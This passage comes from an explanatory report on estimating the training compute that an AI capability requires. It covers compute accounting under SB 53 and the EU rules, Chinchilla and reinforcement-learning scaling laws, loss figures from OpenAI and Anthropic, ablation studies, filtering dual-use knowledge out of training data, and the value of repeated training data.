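| Training a teacher model | May be left out | Not mentioned |
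| Experiments that only taught the staff something | May be left out | Not mentioned |
| Margin of error | 30% | Not mentioned |

The difference can determine whether a model exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 for generating private data. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP under the EU guidelines. Under SB 53 it would be 9 × 10^25 if generating data doesn't count as part of the training run, but the law's text is unclear on whether it counts.

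When a model is trained on data from a teacher model, the legal count of its compute can be far below the total compute behind its capabilities. EU developers have to include the compute for running a teacher to generate private data, but not the compute for training the teacher. The study for the Joint Research Centre would also leave out the compute for generating any data that other models could reuse, on the grounds that a company that makes such data itself should not face a higher count than one that buys it. These exclusions may be sensible for a law, but someone testing a from-scratch claim needs to count the compute for both generating the data and training the teacher.

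Sources also disagree about how to count the compute for combined models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the European Commission would count the training compute of all ten, or 10^26 FLOP. The Joint Research Centre study suggests counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP.

The two estimation methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a developer could apply both in good faith and get results further apart than the 30% margin in the EU guidelines allows.

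Under SB 53, a model's compute count includes its original training, but a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. Someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if the model's total is well above the threshold. The definitions could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

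### Checklist for a published compute figure

1. Find out whether the developer measured the figure or an outsider estimated it. For an estimate, identify the guessed inputs and see how far the result moves when they change.
2. Calculate it both ways if possible. An implied utilisation outside 20% to 60% for pretraining suggests a mistake or a missing stage.
3. List the stages it covers, and check for reinforcement learning, including the compute for generating attempts.
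4. If training started from an existing model, add that model's compute once.
5. If another model supplied training data, record the compute for generating the data separately from the compute for training that model.
6. Check the number format, and use the peak speed and utilisation that go with it.
7. For a data figure, ask how many of the tokens were unique.
8. For a cost, look up the assumed price per chip hour, and whether it includes experiments and staff.
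9. Recount the figure under the conditions of the claim it is supposed to support or refute.

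## Estimating the requirement from scaling laws

A developer with comparable compute counts for a series of runs can fit a curve to the results and estimate how much compute a better model would take. Companies plan their largest pretraining runs this way. The method works best when the target is a pretraining loss close to those already in the series. It is much less reliable for a loss far from them, and less reliable still for a capability level such as an ECI of 174.

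### Fitting the curve

The most widely used scaling law is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss.

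To fit the law, researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of data and record the final losses. They then find the values of $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that most closely reproduce those losses. These values describe one training recipe, and would be different with better data or a better architecture.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, using a formula with no irreducible term. They concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in 2022. After training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, they found that size and data should grow at the same rate. They also popularized the formula above. The law is usually named after Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, which they trained on about 20 tokens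 per parameter.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write that developers who followed the 2020 advice trained their models on too little data. A compute requirement estimated from the 2020 curve would therefore have been too high. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers traced the disagreement between the 2020 advice and Hoffmann's to mundane choices, such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models. The same paper tested Hoffmann's advice on model size and data under various changes and found that it held up.

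### Turning a target loss into compute

Training takes about $C = 6ND$ FLOP, so each compute budget allows many combinations of size and data. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%, which leaves $C$ almost unchanged. The size term then falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the data term rises by about $\beta$ percent. At the best combination these two changes cancel:

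$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with $ND = C/6$ gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If we put these into the two terms of the reducible loss, both fall at the same rate:

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

To invert the law, solve for compute. Going from loss $L_1$ to a lower loss $L_2$ multiplies the compute by

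$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Because $\gamma$ is small, $1/\gamma$ is large, so small errors in the fit become large errors in the estimated compute. Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give $1/\gamma \approx 6.5$, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which reduce that factor to about 49.

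Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of points in one of Hoffmann's figures. They found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. It had also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed that the team had caused the problem by averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them.

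The factors 91 and 49 understate the disagreement, because the two fits also have different values of $E$: 1.693 in Hoffmann's and 1.817 in the refit. "Half the reducible loss" therefore means a different loss in each. For a fixed target loss, the two laws (with Hoffmann's constants unrounded) give these amounts of compute:

| Target loss | Hoffmann's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
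| 1.9 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1.8 | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No amount is enough |

The two formulas describe the same experiments and look much alike on a plot of the runs, but their estimates differ by a factor of three at a loss of 2.0 and by a factor of 21 at 1.9. A loss of 1.8 is below the refit's irreducible loss, so no model could reach it under that formula.

The refit is better but also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03 on $E$. If we lower or raise $E$ by that much and hold the other constants fixed, the compute needed for a loss of 1.9 becomes 3.7 × 10^24 or 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since the other constants would shift to compensate in a real refit. But the estimate for a target could still easily fall on either side of 10^26 FLOP.

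### Extrapolating beyond the runs

Scaling laws owe their good reputation to small errors in predicted loss, but these can correspond to large errors in compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to a grid of training runs that went up to about 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the loss of three runs at about 10^22 FLOP with an average error of 5.2%. At a loss of 2.0, a 5% error is 0.1, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table. In the refit, moving from the first row to the second multiplies the compute by 85.

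Part of the error comes from the formula, which treats the effects of model size and data as independent. Videau and colleagues found that increasing both together helps more than the sum of the separate effects. Adding one constant for this interaction reduced the error on the three large runs to 0.7%. On another team's grid, it reduced the error at the largest scale only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The new formula may well be better, but both tests stop about four orders of magnitude short of 10^26 FLOP. Companies have done larger runs but mostly keep them private.

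The accuracy of a scaling law also depends on tuning, which means choosing a run's settings, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a test that tried different numbers of combinations of settings at each model size and fitted a law to the best results. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

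A badly tuned run has a higher loss than the recipe could have reached. If the small runs in a series are badly tuned, the curve looks too steep and the extrapolated compute is too low. If the large runs are badly tuned, perhaps because they were too expensive to repeat, the estimate is too high. A reader who doesn't know how a developer tuned each run can't tell which of these errors the estimate contains.

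The same researchers fitted the law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, mainly because the estimates of $E$ varied so much. Uncertainty about $E$ can even change which of two recipes looks more efficient. When the researchers compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, the arrangement that was worse at every tested size eventually overtook the other in the extrapolation if each had its own $E$, but never did if they shared one.

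### From loss to capability

The target in the running example is a capability, so we need a second curve that connects loss to capability. There is some reason to expect this connection to be stable. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss had equal capabilities, even when their sizes, architectures and tokenizers differed. Lourie and Cho's team checked this on a few easy benchmarks and found that models with either layer arrangement fell on the same line.

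Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, on some tasks, their models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This might suggest that we can estimate the compute an ability requires by finding the loss at which it appears, then using the scaling law to calculate how much compute is needed to reach that loss.

The scale at which an ability suddenly appears is hard to predict. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, tasks on which models below a certain scale score near chance and larger models do much better. If every small model scores near chance, the ability might appear with twice the compute or a thousand times as much, and their scores can't be used to predict which.

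Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of this suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, scores 0.1%. At 70% it scores 3%, and at 90% it scores 35%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily while the score seems to jump, so a tester who recorded per-token accuracy could have predicted the improvement.

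This helps with prediction but doesn't remove the threshold. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 90% correct, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Changing the measure also doesn't always help. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that some breakthroughs remain abrupt under other metrics.

An analysis of published results for 46 tasks found that scores on 18 of them, or 39%, followed a simple formula in the loss closely enough to extrapolate. On the rest, the scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped. The count is strict in one respect, because it treats a regular S-curve as a failure if the curve is hard to extrapolate. An index that averages many benchmarks should also be smoother than any one of them.

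The choice of text used to measure loss is a more damaging problem. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one pretraining dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, and worse when they measured it on program code. The claim that a capability requires a given loss therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker names the text, and a different choice of text can change which models seem to meet the requirement.

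### Curves for reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which needs its own curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on this problem. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate $P$, the share of attempts that succeeded on problems held back from training. An S-curve fitted well:

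$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

$P_0$ is the starting pass rate and $P_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. Solving for $C$ gives the compute needed for a target pass rate:

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{P - P_0}{P_{\max} - P}\right)^{1/s}$$

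Near the ceiling, the compute estimate is as sensitive to small errors as the pretraining law is near $E$. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 ± 0.02 and a steepness of about 2. From a starting pass rate of 0.2, reaching 0.60 would take 3.7 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ if the true ceiling is 0.63 and 6.3 times if it is 0.61, and would be impossible with any amount of compute if it is 0.59.

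In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters. They then continued the run to 100,000 chip-hours, and it stayed close to the prediction. That is impressive for a process known to be erratic, but it covers only a doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but that those in coding and planning were more scattered.

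The second paper also fitted a formula in which the pass rate rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both formulas matched the data almost perfectly. But for a target well above the observed pass rates, one formula may give a finite compute requirement while the other implies that no amount of compute would be enough.

Ceilings also depend on the training recipe. At one stage of Khatri and colleagues' work, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Before that change, a careful analyst could have fitted the curve and concluded that no amount of compute would bring the pass rate to 0.55. The finished recipe included other improvements that could also get past the old ceiling, so the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well when the researchers removed the extra precision.

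A larger model changed the result even more, beating the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The compute required for reinforcement learning therefore depends on the pretrained model, and a claim about total training compute has to consider both stages together. Khatri and colleagues did not propose a law that combines the two stages, leaving that to future work.

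### The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to study these questions mostly with small models. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their leading ones.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and gives the losses of 13 models. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

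The first of these links was observed after the fact. It shows that a loss of 0.76, together with everything else OpenAI did to the model, was enough for those results, but it doesn't rule out that a model at 0.80 could have produced them with better reinforcement learning or more inference compute. The second link is a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

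Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses in reply. He regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to treating it as a measure of the finished model. Some of his best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which he scored on Anthropic's internal capability index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
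|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. On its own, this comparison shows only that a loss of 0.904 is not enough for a score of 142.5. Refuting the claim that a score requires a certain loss would take a model that reaches that score with a higher loss.

The other two rows, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, supply one. Both models answer without reasoning at length first. Between them, a 0.028 drop in loss corresponds to a 10-point gain in score. Extending that line would suggest that a score of 149 requires a loss of about 0.84, but o3 reached that score at 0.902. Two points make a crude line, but a hundred models of the same kind would have led to the same mistake, because none of them would have had o3's reinforcement learning.

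Anthropic's recent models also rank differently by loss than by score. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8 on the internal index. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. The gap in scores is small and could partly be noise. But if the index is right, an August estimate that a score of 175 requires a loss of 0.238 would have been disproved about a month later.

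These comparisons have weaknesses. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup but OpenAI's models in their public one. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that its figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points between two models with nearly the same loss.

### Whether a capability requires a certain loss

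A capable model does not always need a low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan mentions more practical cases. According to 机器之心, he thinks developers could train with a different objective, or change how training winds down, and get a worse loss without a worse finished model.

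The claim is also false over time for known methods. Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' ECI scores. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress would have continued at about half that pace if pretraining loss had stopped falling.

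Nineteen models is a small sample, and several come from the same developer. Ivanov doubts that the rate carries over to the leading companies' closed models. But the direction of the result is hard to dispute, and it held for loss on code, web text and other material. OpenAI's own figures fit the same pattern. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses.

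Loss is still a better guide than compute when pretraining becomes more efficient, because the compute needed to reach a given loss falls while the capability that goes with that loss may stay about the same. Kaplan argues for this reason that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does. A claim about the loss a capability requires can therefore remain true after pretraining improvements that would refute a claim about compute. Improvements to the stages after pretraining will still make it false, and changes in the pretraining data can too. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, while growth in the ECI has not sped up as much.

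### Using a fitted curve for the running example

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can use a scaling law to work backwards from loss to compute for a model at 174. The two companies published losses without the compute behind each model, and the models were trained with different recipes, so their losses don't lie on one curve. A developer could make a better estimate from its own records.

Suppose the developer fixes its pretraining data, architecture and reinforcement-learning method. It trains well-tuned models with 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, tries several ways of splitting the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and measures each model's ECI. The fitted curve reaches an ECI of 174 at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 95% interval from 6 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26.

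The central estimate is above 10^26 FLOP, but a claim about how much compute the recipe requires should use the low end of the interval, which is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A claim about how much is sufficient should use the high end. Both figures assume that the formula still holds at two to ten times the compute of the largest run, which the interval doesn't test.

The developer could remove most of that doubt with a few runs at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If well-tuned runs at that amount all fell clearly short of 174, they would be strong evidence that this recipe needs at least 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and that evidence would hardly depend on the formula. But a competitor with better data has a different curve and could reach 174 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without contradicting any of the developer's measurements.

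## Removing one ingredient: ablation of methods and data

A scaling curve describes a whole training recipe and does not show which parts matter. To find out, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one part, leave the rest unchanged and train again. An ablation can't by itself establish that a capability requires a particular architecture or kind of data, though people often cite ablations as proof of this.

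### Designing an ablation

To measure how much a filter for web text helps, a team can train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, with the same architecture, test and amount of compute. Filtering leaves less text, so the team also has to decide whether to train the first model on fewer tokens or repeat the remaining text.

Testing two versions of a model with identical settings can be unfair to one of them, because the best settings often change when an ingredient does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, today's standard architecture for language models, with the LSTM, a type of network that was common before the transformer appeared in 2017. A well-regarded LSTM recipe included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The paper's small LSTM reached a loss of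 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it, so keeping dropout would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage. Retuning both versions with equal effort avoids this problem.

Chance also affects the results, since each run starts from random parameters and reads the text in a random order. A careful team repeats each run and trusts a difference only if it is clearly larger than the differences between repeats. It also compares runs at several scales, because an ingredient's effect can change with model size.

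### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into compute. If an old recipe needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and an improved one needs 2 × 10^24, the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* used this measure to compare improvements made after training. Most of the improvements it surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some helped as much as increasing it more than twentyfold.

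The gain can differ between small and large runs, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function $f$ of compute. The new recipe with $C/f(C)$ FLOP performs as well as the old one with $C$ FLOP.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a developer trains a model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP using the improved recipe, and the gain is still 4 at that scale, the effective compute is 10^26 FLOP relative to the old recipe. Someone who mistook that for actual compute would overestimate the compute the developer needs by a factor of four.

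### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that factor by experiment. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with an older alternative. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

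| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | Less than 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they don't multiply. The product of these gains and the gain from replacing the LSTM is 21.7, but the modern transformer was measured to be 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T because the other parts no longer fit. Removing one component at a time from a model can exaggerate that component's value in the same way.

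They then included rough estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The combined factor was about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The explanation they propose is that a few innovations are worth much more in large runs. To test it, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 20 and 29 million parameters. Above an irreducible loss of 1.9, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ and the LSTM's to $C^{-0.067}$. For the two to reach the same loss, the ratio of their compute must be

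$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \;\propto\; C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \;\approx\; C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. When the researchers put four older components back into the transformer, the exponent hardly changed, so the value of those components depends little on scale.

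The other innovation that depends on scale is the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for compute in 2023. An ablation at 10^20 FLOP would therefore have made the correction look unimportant. If Hoffmann's law holds up to 10^26 FLOP, the gain there is about 130, and a developer who ignored the correction would waste more than 99% of the compute.

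All the listed innovations together give a gain of 3,360 times when extrapolated to 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the correction a factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations together a factor of 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20 times.

The qualitative finding is more reliable than the number 3,360. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there are data. Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the paper for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and the current version still extrapolates over more than four. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the 22,000 may be ten times too high, so a close match between the two totals would not mean much.

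A gain also depends on the recipe chosen for comparison. If a mixture-of-experts transformer has a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary transformer, and developers train the same kind of model with more compute every year, its gain over an LSTM still keeps growing. Reported effective compute can therefore grow fast during a period in which nobody improved the method.

### How small ablations mislead

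Small ablations understate the value of some ingredients in large runs. Mixture of experts may be one of them. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grew with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one putting it at 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

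Other ingredients matter only under conditions absent from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so their ablations could not detect the value of methods for handling long documents. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on LessWrong, describes those methods as probably very important but hard to quantify. Some components mainly keep large runs from failing, so a change that saves 5% of the compute at 3 million parameters might make a run with a trillion parameters possible.

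Ablations of data filters tend to err in the opposite direction. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) sampled about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, the models trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of those trained on filtered text. At 330 million parameters or more, with enough training, the models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions. Someone who ran only the small experiment would probably have concluded that a good model needs filtered data.

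One reason is that a strict filter leaves so little text that a long run has to repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same reversal in models trained on images with captions. Keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best in short runs, but a looser filter worked better in runs 20 times as long.

For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could give better results than filtered text from about 10^30 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute in the running example, so filtering probably still helps at 10^26 FLOP.

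*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared data with methods directly. It combined model recipes published between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from the oldest to the newest data was 12.0, and the gain from the oldest to the newest model recipe was 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but the gain measured for both together works out to about 15, so here too the separate gains overstate the total.

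Patel and Han warn that their small models may overstate the value of careful data selection, because large models have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. They also think that better model recipes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and the ranking of data above methods may well be different at 10^26 FLOP.

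### Filtering knowledge out of a model

Data ablations can also test whether a model needs certain documents to learn a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology, which can help people cause harm as well as prevent it. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. They repeated a small part of the filtered data so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

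The researchers measured the effect with harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, a flaw that could have hidden the result. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not visibly fall.

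The effect of filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small amount in absolute terms. It is about 1/1,800 of the tokens in the original training, so the result doesn't show that the effect would withstand fine-tuning by a determined developer with a large budget and good data.

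Supplying the information at run time undid much of the protection. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well, as the unfiltered model did. With this recipe, a model needed to train on the removed documents only if it had to answer without looking up the facts. Anyone claiming that a capability requires certain training data therefore has to say whether the permitted methods include search.

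Filtering also seems to work for some capabilities and not others. Earlier efforts to filter out toxic text did not produce models that reliably resisted generating it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that a model can learn from only a few documents, but fails for general tendencies. This is a hypothesis, since they tested one model size and one subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering in compute, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents, an unfiltered model could match the filtered model's loss on medical text with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens, including those in documents about other subjects, the unfiltered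 model needed one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

Part of the difference between 30 and 7,000 may come from the measure, since token filtering acts directly on the loss. But the difference also shows how hard it is to remove a subject completely. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray quotations in its English training documents. A model that keeps a capability after filtering may have learned it from text that the filter missed.

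### Why a drop does not establish a requirement

Suppose a developer reaches an ECI of 174 with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, using a special collection of programming tasks. Without the collection, the same recipe needs 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach that score. A different recipe might still reach 174 without those tasks using less than 10^26 FLOP.

That gets the inequality backwards. Write $M_{-x}$ for the permitted methods that do without the collection. The developer has found one of them that succeeds with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so

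$$C^*(M_{-x}) \le 2.4 \times 10^{26}$$

Another team might generate similar tasks automatically and reach 174 with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer chose the rest of the recipe to work with the collection and did not try to build the best recipe without it.

The comparison of LSTMs and transformers has the same limit. The curves suggest that a developer would need thousands of times as much compute to match a large transformer with an LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues used a standard early LSTM rather than a later variant, and they acknowledge that extensive tuning might improve how LSTMs scale, as years of work did for transformers. Their experiment is good evidence that this LSTM recipe scales badly, but much weaker evidence that a frontier model requires a transformer.

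People make the same mistake about data in forecasts of AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses the objection that automating work would take millions of recorded examples from every job, and that collecting them might take decades. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. An ablation in which an AI agent got worse with fewer recordings would not settle whether automation requires them, because it would leave simulated tasks, practice on the job and more efficient learning methods untested.

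An ablation can refute the claim that a capability requires a particular dataset, if a model trained without that dataset still acquires the capability. But one ingredient can make up for the loss of another. For example, removing either of two overlapping datasets may not hurt performance, while removing both hurts it a great deal. Someone who removed them only one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model needs neither.

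To support a claim that an ingredient is required, researchers have to remove it and then give a capable team time and compute to make up for the loss in any way it likes. If the team tried many substitutes and all failed, the claim would be far better supported than after a single retraining.

### Repeated text and extra compute instead of new data

Researchers have tested substitutes for new text more thoroughly than substitutes for most other ingredients. The simplest substitute is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much additional epochs (passes through the dataset) help. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

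They summarized their results with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ is a fitted constant of about 15. For 100 billion unique tokens this gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
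| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 370 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 trillion |

The formula overestimates the value of repeated data at high numbers of passes because it assumes that repetition never does harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. In their experiments, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The 2023 formula predicts this only after about 25 passes.

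Muennighoff and colleagues also found that when text is scarce, adding program code could double the effective amount of data, even on tests of ordinary language. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when data is scarce, diffusion models, which have a different training objective, outperform models trained to predict the next token.

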